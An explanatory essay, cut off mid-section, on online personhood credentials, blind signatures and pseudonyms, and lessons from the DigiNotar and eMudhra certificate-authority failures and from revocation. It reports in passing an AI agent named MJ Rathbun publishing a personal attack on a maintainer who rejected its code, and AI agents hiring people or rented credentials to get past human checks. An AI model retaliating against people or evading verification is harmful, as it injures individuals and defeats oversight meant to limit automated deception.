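# What certificate authorities and national digital IDs teach about verifying humans online

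## How a credential can show that a person is present

A digital credential is a signed statement about its holder that other people can check. An issuer checks some fact and signs the statement, a holder carries it, and a relying party (a website, a service or a program) accepts it and acts on it. Certificate authorities (CAs), which are companies or public bodies, issue every secure website a certificate that binds its name to a cryptographic key. National electronic identity programmes (e-IDs) issue similar credentials to people, who use them to log in to services, sign documents or prove facts about themselves. A personhood credential, a newer idea that follows the same pattern, would show a website that its holder is a real person and reveal nothing else about them. Each person could hold only a limited number.

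### Why websites want such proof

For most of the web's history, sites counted each network address as one user. Where that failed, they set a puzzle (a CAPTCHA) that people could solve and programs could not. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) gathers evidence that neither method still works. More than 53% of web traffic in 2025 was automated. One program passes every challenge of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 in no more attempts than a person needs, and tests of seven solving services and six AI agents found puzzle-based defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail where a site demands a realistic interface and a believable trail of actions, but solvers catch up with each new defence within months.

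The traffic figure is the weaker part of this evidence because it counts search crawlers and other harmless scripts along with fraud. The damage to a site comes from one person appearing as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, expects "Sybil collapse" in any system that assumes its users are separate people, such as reviews, petitions and public consultations. This happened in 2017, before language models were any good, when bots sent the US Federal Communications Commission nearly 18 million comments on net neutrality, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

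DiResta also describes an "attribution collapse", in which nobody can tell whether an AI agent is acting as a person, for a person or in place of one. Her example is an agent using the name MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code, while its operator stayed hidden.

Sites can also filter users by phone number, e-mail address or payment card, but Adler and colleagues argue that these are too easy to get in bulk. They also argue that asking for a selfie with a driving licence reveals far more information than the site needs, and that AI image tools are getting better at faking such photos.

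### One credential from enrolment to use

Suppose a country's tax office issues personhood credentials, one option Adler and colleagues suggest. Alice applies with her tax number. The office checks whether that number already has a credential, a step called deduplication. If it doesn't, the office signs one, which her phone stores. The office has a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. Only the private key, which the office keeps secret, can produce its signature. The office publishes the public key so that anyone can check the signature.

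Some weeks later, Alice opens an account on a discussion forum. The forum asks for proof that she is a person and lists the issuers it accepts. Her phone uses the credential to generate a proof and sends it to the forum, which checks it against the tax office's public key. The forum never contacts the tax office, so the office does not find out that Alice joined.

A website certificate involves the same three roles. The operator of example.org generates a key pair on its server and asks a CA for a certificate. The CA checks that the applicant controls the name example.org, then signs a statement that binds the name to the server's public key. The visitor's browser, which is the relying party, checks the CA's signature and makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key, so an impostor can't impersonate the site with just a copy of the certificate.

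The browser also needs a way to tell which signatures to trust. A CA reserves its most valuable key, the root, for authorising intermediate CAs, which sign the certificates of ordinary sites. The browser follows the signatures from the site's certificate through the intermediate to the root, and accepts the chain if that root is on its built-in list. Each browser or operating-system maker runs a root programme to decide which CAs belong on the list.

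A root programme can change the terms for everyone at short notice. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting CA keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common signature method based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Visitors to a site whose chain contains such a key will see a full-page warning. Site operators had 102 days to install a replacement. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) explains that the affected key belongs to the CA, often to an intermediate, so Chrome can stop trusting a site because of a key the site's operator did not choose.

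| | Website certificate | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certificate authority | Government office, company or other trusted body |
| What the issuer checks | Control of a website's name | That the applicant is a person with no earlier credential from this issuer |
| Holder | Website | Person |
| Relying party | Visitor's browser | Website |
| What the relying party learns | The site's name and public key | That some person holds a valid credential |
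| Who picks the accepted issuers | Browser and operating-system makers | Each website |

### The 2024 proposal and its bounded number

Staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, academics, and people from firms that build digital identity products were among those who wrote the 2024 proposal. It sets two requirements for a personhood system. First, the issuer must aim to give each eligible person only one credential, and must make credentials expire or re-check their holders periodically, so that stolen and sold ones go out of circulation. Second, use must be unlinkable, which means that each site sees a pseudonym that works only there, and nobody can connect one person's pseudonyms across sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

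Adler and colleagues prefer a system with several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that everyone can hold more than one but only a limited number. If people could collect unlimited credentials, issuers would need to store almost nothing about them, but the credentials would do little against mass deception. A single issuer that gave everyone exactly one credential would set a tight limit, but it could also decide who takes part in online life.

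A forum that accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential would let Alice open at most 5 × 3 = 15 accounts. If she is a troll, she could still be a nuisance with 15 accounts, but far less of one than with a thousand. Each issuer the forum adds raises the limit by three for every user. If even one issuer stops checking for duplicates or secretly makes credentials for itself, the limit disappears. The limit therefore holds only if every issuer on the forum's list is honest and competent, which is a stronger condition than having several issuers to choose from.

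With a working bound, a site can keep Alice out once she has been banned and has used up her other credentials. It can also admit AI agents that a person vouches for. The authors expect operators with nothing to hide to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. They also warn that, for the same reason, readers may discount what an unverified person writes or dismiss it as disinformation. A hostile government could then weaken its critics by denying them credentials. Some people will also speak less freely because they fear a link to their legal name, whether or not the link exists.

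Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identification and that refugees may struggle to keep any credential that depends on it. Older people, a common target of AI-powered scams, may find frequent checks hard to manage. Adler and colleagues also worry about the power of issuers that choose which services to support, of sites that choose which issuers to accept, and of issuers with a financial stake in a linked cryptocurrency. An issuer might exploit flaws that only it knows about, and a dishonest site might trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending to renew a credential.

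Ordinary users may not want what the designers want. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) reports interviews with 23 people, many of whom distrusted the idea because they didn't know its risks. Asked to sketch a better system, participants proposed periodic biometric checks and government supervision of issuers. The sample is too small to be strong evidence of what users in general want, but both suggestions would have issuers or governments handle more personal information, which the 2024 proposal tries to minimize.

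### How the proof hides the holder

If the tax office puts an ordinary signature on a credential with a serial number, and Alice shows it to two sites, the sites can match the number and the office can look up whose it is. Websites don't have this problem because a site's owner wants everyone to recognise it. Two techniques solve the problem for people, and both can be explained with small numbers.

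The cryptographer David Chaum devised blind signatures for electronic payments. With a blind signature, the issuer signs something it cannot read. Suppose the tax office uses the signature method RSA, with 33 and 3 as its public numbers and 7 as its private number. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

1. Alice's phone picks a random token, 19, and a random mask, 2. It multiplies the token by the mask cubed: 19 × 8 = 152, which leaves 20. It sends the 20.
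2. The office checks that Alice is due a token and raises 20 to its private power, 7. The result leaves 26, which it sends back.
3. The phone divides out the mask, 26 ÷ 2 = 13, and now holds a valid signature on 19.
4. Alice gives a site the pair 19 and 13. The site cubes the signature, 13³ = 2,197, which leaves 19, and accepts.

The office saw 20 and 26, and the site saw 19 and 13. Some mask would have turned any token Alice could have used into 20, so the office's records are equally consistent with every possible token.

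A blind token lets Alice into a site, but the site cannot recognise her when she returns, so it cannot ban her either. The issuer can limit how many tokens she gets. A site that wants lasting accounts needs a site-specific pseudonym, an identifier that stays the same for one person at one site and matches nothing elsewhere. Suppose Alice's phone holds a secret number, 5, and each site's name determines a public number, 2 for site A and 3 for site B. Her pseudonym is the site's number raised to the power of her secret number, this time keeping only the remainder after division by 23. At A, 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. At B, 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13. If she tries to open a second account at A, her pseudonym is 9 again.

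Alice must also show that the 9 is hers without revealing the 5. Her phone does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The phone picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. Site A replies with a random challenge, 3, and the phone answers 4 + 3 × 5 = 19. The site then checks that 2¹⁹ and 16 × 9³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, and both leave 3. Someone who didn't know the 5 could prepare an answer to one guessed challenge but not to the others, and with numbers of realistic size the guess has almost no chance of being right. The random 4 keeps the site from working back from 19 to 5. A complete proof also shows, again in zero knowledge, that an accepted issuer signed the 5. The issuer has to sign the 5 without seeing it, because otherwise it could calculate Alice's pseudonyms.

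Adler and colleagues left the choice of cryptography open. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what such a system must guarantee, including resistance to Sybil attacks and unlinkability across contexts, and gives efficient constructions that meet those definitions. The framework combines personhood credentials from trusted authorities with "relationship credentials" that people issue to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings. Its guarantees cover only the protocol, so it has to assume that the authority at the root enrolled a real person, and enrolled that person only once, which no proof of this type can establish.

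### Whether AI can get past the scheme

The 2024 proposal relies on its authors' claim that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography.

The claim about passing offline still seems right for checks done in person, since a chatbot cannot walk into a tax office. But enrolment through a phone camera is hardly offline, and Adler and colleagues themselves want standards bodies to reconsider how much confidence a selfie check deserves. An AI agent with a budget could also hire a person to pass the check for it. DiResta mentions a service named RentAHuman, through which AI agents hire people for errands in the physical world.

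The claim about cryptography has held up less well. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme proposed to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither result affected a system in use. A comment that Willison (2026) published that week welcomed the timing and argued that the internet is moving to new algorithms anyway, so hard testing now will show which ones deserve trust.

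Google DeepMind's November result concerned older cryptography that some systems still use. Its AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves, while 2048-bit and longer keys remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the computation fell by a factor of 3.5, but that one forgery still takes four billion queries. If those queries are requests for signatures, as in most attacks of this type, a national issuer that signs once per resident would never answer enough of them. The finding is a reason to retire short keys, but it poses little danger to a new personhood system.

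The December disclosures are more serious. On 2 December three US cybersecurity bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had reported discoveries that affect cryptography in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several cryptographic methods, some of which commonly secure websites. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

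The joint statement does not name an algorithm. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Google's decision to drop P-256 is consistent with this inference but does not prove it. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who says the company received a briefing but does not say from whom, advises people to assume that RSA is affected too. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said they saw no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. Some former officials told Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, that the measures were mostly preparation for an uncertain future. Both articles appeared before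 the companies confirmed the weaknesses, so they now carry less weight. Still, nobody has described an attack on a live system.

In the toy example, anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the tax office's private number and sign unlimited tokens. A forger who did this to a real issuer would need no passports or accomplices, and the cap on accounts would disappear at every site that accepts the issuer's tokens. Whether privacy survives depends on the technique. The blind signature described above stays private however powerful computers become, because any of the issuer's records could match any token. But the pseudonyms can be linked by someone who works out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9. That person learns that Alice's secret is 5 and can calculate that she is 13 at site B, even years later, from saved records.

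AI has now found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on, so a personhood system has to be able to change its algorithms after launch. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the ability to swap algorithms has become the measure of readiness for security in general. Replacement algorithms exist for website certificates. NIST's standards cover key agreement and ordinary signatures but not blind signatures, so a personhood issuer that wants to switch has more work to do.

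### Who is typing

A personhood credential shows that a person vouched for an account, but not that the person is present while the account is in use. Porcelli's design deliberately allows for this. A user can let a program browse on her behalf within her own quota, and the credential shows the site only that a person vouches for the program. A page that a person vouches for may also have been made by a machine.

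Alice may also rent out her credential by letting a stranger's program use it for money. Users of Idena, an earlier system that tested people with puzzles they all had to solve at the same time, rented their keys to operators who controlled many keys. Adler and colleagues expect that wherever a site sets no limit per credential, people in "authentication farms" will verify accounts and pass them to AI. They defend the scheme on the grounds that it limits the scale of deception. A fraudster who gives a verified dating profile to an AI agent can still deceive people, but only through one profile at a time. That defence holds as long as credentials are scarce and expensive to rent, and the price depends on how many people are poor or careless enough to rent theirs out.

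Certificate authorities and national e-IDs have faced versions of these problems for decades, under easier and harder conditions. A website's name is public, and a site whose key leaks can get a new key the same day. A person cannot get a new face, and may have good reason to keep a name private. Five questions bring out the differences from one system to the next:

- Whom does everybody have to trust?
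- What happens after someone steals or breaks a key?
- Whom does the system shut out?
- Who can watch people use it?
- Who pays for it, and what do they get in return?

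## Two compromised certificate authorities: DigiNotar in 2011 and eMudhra in 2026

A browser accepts a certificate for any website from any CA on its list. Google's visitors are therefore at risk if any other CA on the list signs a false certificate for google.com, however carefully Google chooses its own. This happened in 2011, after an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. In October 2026 a researcher found that eMudhra, an Indian CA, had made eight signing keys so weak that anybody could have forged certificates with them, without breaking into anything.

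### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar sold certificates to businesses and, under a separate government scheme, to Dutch public bodies. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in and published its final findings in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through public web servers that ran outdated software, moved into the office network, and on 1 July reached the signing servers, which had no direct connection to the internet. All the signing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one username and a weak password gave access to all of them.

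DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware that signs on request without releasing them. This didn't stop the intruder, who controlled the servers that sent the requests. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531, for names that included Google, Skype, the Tor Project and the CIA. It could not rule out more, because DigiNotar stored its logs on the same servers and the intruder had tampered with them.

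DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when a routine check found certificates that were not in its records. It revoked the ones it found and brought in outside help, but told neither the browser makers nor the public. It also missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com. From early August, somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The attacker could read e-mail and passwords, and could copy login cookies that would later open a mailbox without a password. Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. Those requests came from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

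In late August, Chrome refused to open Gmail for a user in Iran, who raised the alarm by asking about it on Google's help forum. Chrome had a short built-in list of the CAs allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Other browsers showed no warning. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after signing it and 41 days after discovering the break-in.

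Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* describes DigiNotar as the first CA whose failure forced browsers to remove a root entirely. The removal was harder because Dutch government agencies used DigiNotar certificates for tax services and for DigiD, the national login. At the government's request, Mozilla at first kept trusting the certificates under the government scheme. Fox-IT then found traces of the intruder on the servers behind those certificates too. In the early hours of 3 September, the interior minister announced that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar, and the government took over its operations. Microsoft still delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so that agencies could replace their certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

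### How Certificate Transparency works

Google could not have known about the false certificate in July 2011, because nobody outside DigiNotar could see what it had signed. In 2012 Google proposed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them. Chrome was enforcing it by 2018. It works as follows:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the CA sends a draft to several public logs, which different organisations run.
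2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The CA puts these promises into the finished certificate.
4. The visitor's browser checks the promises along with the CA's signature, and rejects a certificate that has too few.
5. Site owners, or services that work for them, search the logs for certificates they did not order.

If the system had existed in 2011, Chrome would have rejected the google.com certificate unless it had been logged. If the intruder had logged it on 10 July, Google would have had more than three weeks to find it before anyone used it in Iran. Tampering with DigiNotar's records would not have hidden the logged certificate, because the logs are on other organisations' servers.

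A log's operator might also be dishonest, so the log is structured to expose tampering. The operator computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the certificate changes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left, which it signs and publishes. To prove that the third certificate is in a log of eight, the operator supplies three fingerprints: the fourth certificate's, the combined one for the first two, and the combined one for the last four. Anyone can redo the hashing and check the result against the published fingerprint. For a log of a billion certificates, 30 fingerprints are enough. If the operator deletes an old entry, it can no longer prove that today's log extends yesterday's.

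Zeltser writes that the logs make a wrongly issued certificate detectable within minutes, "but only if someone watches". In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for translating website names into network addresses. Cloudflare's alerts had missed them, but an outside researcher caught them.

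### Eight keys that anyone could find

eMudhra won the trust of the browser makers in 2018 with the help of its record in the government's Digital India programme, according to MK, in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list*. On 30 April 2025 it created eight intermediate CA keys, six for websites and two for signing software.

The keys use an elliptic curve called P-384. The private key is a number, and the public key is a fixed point on the curve added to itself that many times. Computing the point from the number is easy, but recovering the number from the point is impractical if the number is a random one of 384 bits, because there are too many possibilities to try. The private numbers behind eMudhra's certificates were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Each fits in a single byte, so an attacker has at most 255 values to test.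 *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering all eight from the public certificates on a laptop in less than a second. The certificates look normal because even the public key produced by the number 4 is valid and passes every structural check.

In May 2025 Sectigo, another CA, signed certificates for the same eight keys with one of its own roots. This is called cross-signing, and CAs do it so that a newer CA's certificates also work in software that trusts only the older CA. Each weak key therefore had two certificates, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo, so a program that dropped eMudhra's root but kept Sectigo's could still accept a forgery.

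A researcher known as Wayne reported the keys to eMudhra, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla on 17 October 2026. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public site about the incident, Wayne proved that the keys were compromised by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight. Anyone who had looked at the certificates in the 17 months before the report could have worked out the keys, and nobody can say whether anyone did. Helme stresses that this differs from an ordinary theft, where investigators can at least ask when the key was stolen and who has it now.

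### Who blocked the keys, and who stayed exposed

Jackson wrote in Mozilla's announcement, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, that the report arrived at 20:06 UTC and Firefox was blocking the certificates less than three hours later. Google had received its report at 18:05 UTC. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), Chrome blocked the keys themselves, which blocked both eMudhra's and Sectigo's certificates in one step. Neither Firefox nor Chrome users had to update or restart their browser.

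| Date in October 2026 | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Google | Blocked the eight keys in Chrome |
| 17 | Mozilla | Blocked the intermediate certificates in Firefox |
| 19 | Apple | Blocked them on its devices |
| 20 | Microsoft | Blocked them on its platforms |
| 20 | Mozilla | Removed eMudhra's root from the list of trusted CAs that much other software copies |

The logs contained no website certificates from any of the eight intermediates. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari all require website certificates to be logged, so they would have rejected any forged certificate from these intermediates even before the block.

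Most other software had no such protection. Helme lists the download tool curl, the programming languages Python, Go and Java, and the version-control tool Git among programs that by default read a stored list of trusted CAs and check neither revocation nor the logs, so eMudhra's revocation of the intermediates did not protect them. Many developers' tools install software by downloading a script and running it without checking a separate signature. An attacker who could intercept that download and present a forged certificate could run code on the developer's machine. Automated build systems are an even better target because they often hold the keys to a company's cloud accounts.

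Each of these programs needed its own fix. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists patched versions of Ubuntu, Debian, Go, Node.js and many others, and marks the fixes for the FreeBSD operating system and the JavaScript tool Bun as pending. In *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026), Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype says that most organisations have no inventory of the CA lists built into their products. He expects old releases, forgotten containers and embedded devices to stay exposed longest. eMudhra's intermediate certificates were not due to expire until April 2040.

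Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) describes how the company patched its own systems and looked for signs of attack. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) reports that Cloudflare counted that many attempted connections in one week. In about 160 of them, the name in the certificate did not match the site requested. These figures are weak evidence of crime because they count attempts rather than attackers, and by then people were checking their own software against public test sites that used the compromised certificates.

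### The inquiry and the withdrawal

India's IT ministry set up a special team to investigate. The New Indian Express' *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (2026) reports that the ministry called the effect on Indian websites and applications "very limited" and accused some social media accounts of fear-mongering. The ministry also said that eMudhra has two separate businesses, and that the incident did not affect the one that issues signature certificates and provides electronic signing services within India, under a regulator that belongs to the ministry. The other business issues the certificates that browsers trust.

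The ministry's assessment needs some caution because the ministry's own regulator supervises the company. At least two Indian government sites stopped loading for some people. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public case file on the incident, links to complaints about the Telecommunication Engineering Centre's site and the portal where small businesses register. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, described a graver risk than the ministry did, warning of stolen logins, financial fraud and malicious software that would appear to come from a trusted publisher.

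On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website-certificate business. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, said that the business brought in only 1% of revenue while the cost of compliance kept rising, and he blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. He added that the company had revoked the certificates within 14 hours and that no breach had resulted. He could not have known that there was no breach, because so much software leaves no trace in the logs. eMudhra promised to keep its revocation services running until every certificate it had issued expired or was replaced by the customer. It also appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). Mozilla's case was still open on 10 November.

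*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the most recent explanation of the cause, which eMudhra gave in its replies to Mozilla and Google. A CA creates its important keys in a "ceremony", a procedure that participants follow step by step from a script. Some of eMudhra's customers needed to keep their data in the United States or Europe, so the company planned to move these keys to data centres there. To rehearse the move, it added steps to its usual script to encrypt each key for transport, decrypt it, and load it back into the hardware that stores keys.

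The original keys were sound, but after the rehearsal the hardware held two objects for each CA with the same label and different contents. The certificates used the re-imported objects, which contained the tiny numbers. The company had earlier blamed a code flaw that created a second, weaker pair of keys. Neither account explains how a 384-bit number shrank to one byte. Comparing the two public keys would have exposed the mistake, because different private keys cannot share a public key.

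Hochstein points out that the move and the rehearsal were both meant to reduce risk. eMudhra also said that only one of the eight intermediates ever went into operation, so the company put the whole web at risk for keys it hardly used.

### What fifteen years of repairs changed

Browser makers now act much faster. In 2011, Mozilla had to release a new version of Firefox to remove DigiNotar, and the update protected only users who installed it. In 2026, Mozilla blocked eMudhra's certificates within three hours, using a channel that dates from 2015.

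The logs also helped investigators determine the extent of misuse. Fox-IT spent about a year on DigiNotar and still could not say how many false certificates existed. For eMudhra's six website keys, a search of the logs showed within days that nobody had used them against the main browsers. Investigators could not run the same search for the two software-signing keys because, as Zeltser notes, software signing has no equivalent public log that browsers enforce.

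But the repairs did little to catch a bad issuer early. Auditors had approved DigiNotar before the break-in, and eMudhra's weak keys passed two independent audits. Sectigo also signed those keys without noticing the flaw. Audits mostly check whether a CA follows its procedures, and eMudhra had approved the change to its key ceremony. Anyone could have found the flaw by trying 255 numbers on the public certificates, but for 17 months no CA, auditor or browser maker seems to have done so, and an outsider eventually found the weak keys. DigiNotar discovered its own break-in but missed the google.com certificate until a user in Iran asked about it in public.

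The penalties differed too. Certificates were DigiNotar's main business, and losing browser trust destroyed it within a month, while eMudhra gave up 1% of its revenue. Anyone holding eMudhra's keys could have forged a certificate for any bank in the world, a risk far out of proportion to what the company earned from them. Browser makers can also expel a CA for a record of misconduct even if no key was stolen or broken, as they did with Symantec in 2018 and Entrust in 2024.

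### The weakest issuer

Suppose a browser accepts 100 issuers, and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in any one year. If failures are independent, the chance that none is compromised in a given year is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore about 39% a year and more than 99% over ten years. With only five issuers, it would be 2.5% a year and 22% over ten years.

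The 0.5% figure is only illustrative. Failures are also not fully independent, because issuers buy the same hardware and software. In 2017, for example, Estonia's cards had weak keys because of a flaw in a chip that other customers also used. Shared faults make a year without any failure more likely than calculated, but they also make failures affect several issuers at once.

Better security at each issuer is of limited help, because bringing the yearly risk for the group of 100 down to 1% would require each issuer to cut its own risk fiftyfold, from 0.5% to 0.01%. Website owners can also publish a record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their site, and CAs have had to check it since 2017. This prevents mistakes by honest CAs, but somebody who forges certificates with a CA's private key can skip the check.

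A site that accepts personhood credentials has more freedom than a website owner because it chooses its own issuers. The discussion forum in the earlier example could accept five issuers instead of 100, but this would exclude some people. eMudhra was one of very few Indian CAs that the major browsers trusted, yet an Indian website can get a certificate just as easily from a CA abroad, since anyone can check control of a website's name from anywhere. But checking that Alice is a person who has not enrolled before requires records or offices where she lives. If the forum drops her country's only issuer, she may be unable to get a credential it accepts.

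### A false credential that names nobody

A false website certificate contains the name of the site it impersonates, so Google can find one by searching the logs for google.com. The same kind of search can't find a false personhood credential, because the credential contains no name.

An intruder who took over the tax office's signing server, as one did at DigiNotar, could have it sign 10,000 secret numbers that belong to nobody. The intruder could then open 30,000 accounts on a forum that allows three per credential. Every proof would pass the forum's check because the office's key signed the numbers. Alice and the other genuine holders would notice no loss, so no user would have a reason to complain as the one in Iran did. The fake accounts would also look the same as those of new members who joined honestly.

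Unlinkability also protects the intruder. The forum cannot tell that any of the 30,000 accounts belong together, and the tax office cannot match a suspicious account to an enrolment.

Someone could also enrol under Alice's tax number. That fraud does have a victim, but she finds out only if she applies for a credential herself and the office rejects her as a duplicate, and she may never want one.

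### Why a public log of people would not work

A log that listed every holder by name would let Alice look for a credential she had not requested. It would also permanently publish who had enrolled and when. Website owners accept this kind of exposure, but a refugee, or a journalist in a country where the government distrusts the scheme, could not remove their name later, because the log is useful only if nobody can delete entries.

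Replacing names with hashes would not solve this. A nine-digit tax number has only a billion possible values, so a computer that tries ten million a second could hash them all in 100 seconds and match every entry to its number. The office could prevent this by mixing a long random value into each hash, and give each holder the value for their own entry. Alice could then find her own credential in the log, but she couldn't recognize an entry that a stranger made under her tax number. The 10,000 credentials that belong to no one would have no holder to look for them.

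A private check would serve Alice better. She could prove her identity to the tax office and ask whether it has issued a credential under her number, just as people ask a lender for their credit record. She would learn if someone had taken her place, and nothing would be published, but she would have to trust the office to answer truthfully.

### What a personhood system could log instead

Issuers, unlike holders, have no claim to anonymity, so a personhood system could require each issuer to publish its signing keys in an append-only log, and sites could reject any key missing from the log. Researchers could then test every key for known weaknesses, as Wayne did using only eMudhra's public certificates.

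Publishing the keys would also protect privacy. A dishonest issuer could sign Alice's credential with a key it used for nobody else, and any site that learned which key her proof relied on would recognise her. The issuer can't single her out this way if the log lists one key for a million holders and her phone accepts only that key.

Issuers could also publish how many credentials they have issued, renewed and cancelled. In a country with five million eligible adults, an issuer that reports 5.6 million valid credentials has at least 600,000 too many. This check is crude, because if only four million adults have enrolled, a dishonest issuer could add nearly a million false credentials before the total looked impossible. The official count would also leave out any credentials that an intruder signed in secret.

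The count can expose the intruder only if it is tied to the credentials, as Certificate Transparency ties a certificate to its log entry. One way would be to publish a random-looking entry for each credential and require the holder's phone to prove, in zero knowledge, that its credential matches some entry without revealing which. A credential outside the log would then fail at every site, so the intruder would have to add 10,000 entries, and the tax office would find 10,000 more entries than people it had enrolled. The log would have to publish entries in large batches, because otherwise someone who saw Alice leave the office could pick out her entry when it appeared a minute later.

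This design still does not catch an issuer that cheats on purpose, because the issuer can invent enrolments to match the entries. Outside auditors could pick entries at random and require the issuer to produce the person behind each one. If 1% of entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are false, which would mean 5,000 false credentials in a system with five million holders, the chance falls to 26%. People in the sample would have to reveal to an auditor that they hold a credential, but the auditor would not learn where they use it.

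When the office discovers surplus entries in the log, it can compare the log with its enrolment records and cancel the entries that match nobody. At DigiNotar that comparison was unreliable because the intruder had tampered with the records too. A personhood issuer in the same position would have to withdraw its signing key and enrol everyone again, which for a national issuer would mean calling in millions of people. The Dutch government needed extra time just to replace the certificates on its agencies' servers.

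## Revocation from Heartbleed to short-lived certificates

A CA rarely has to withdraw its own signing key. Much more often, a single website's key leaks and the CA has to revoke that site's certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. The CA can do this in minutes, but informing every browser is harder, because the thief holds a certificate with a genuine signature and an expiry date that may be months away.

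### Lists and live queries

The older method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates the CA has revoked. Each certificate contains the web address of the list where its revocation would appear. To check a site, a browser downloads the list and looks for the serial number of the site's certificate.

To check one certificate against a revocation list, a browser has to download the whole list. For *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) collected 2,800 lists every day for six months. Half the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 kB, and the largest list, one of Apple's, was 76 MB.

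With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA's server instead of downloading a list of revoked certificates. The server returns a signed response that gives the certificate's status as good, revoked or unknown. The exchange usually takes less than a kilobyte, but the browser has to wait for the response before loading the page. One criticism, from an opinion piece by APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, is that only the CA that issued a certificate can provide its status, so no other CA can step in if that CA's server fails.

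If a revocation check gets no answer, the browser can refuse to open the page. A fault at one CA would then take down every site that uses it, and users would blame the browser. The browser can instead carry on as if the certificate were good, which engineers call soft-fail. In 2015 every major desktop browser except Internet Explorer did this for site certificates.

Soft-fail makes the revocation check nearly useless against an attack. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept traffic between the victim and the real site, for instance on the same wireless network, and can then also block the query to the CA. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* credits this point to the security engineer Adam Langley.

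A variant called stapling has the website fetch the CA's answer and send it with the certificate. This removes the delay, but site owners have to switch it on, and in 2015 only about 3% of certificates had it on at every server that used them. A thief can also leave the answer out, and a browser that soft-fails will accept the certificate anyway.

### What site owners did after Heartbleed

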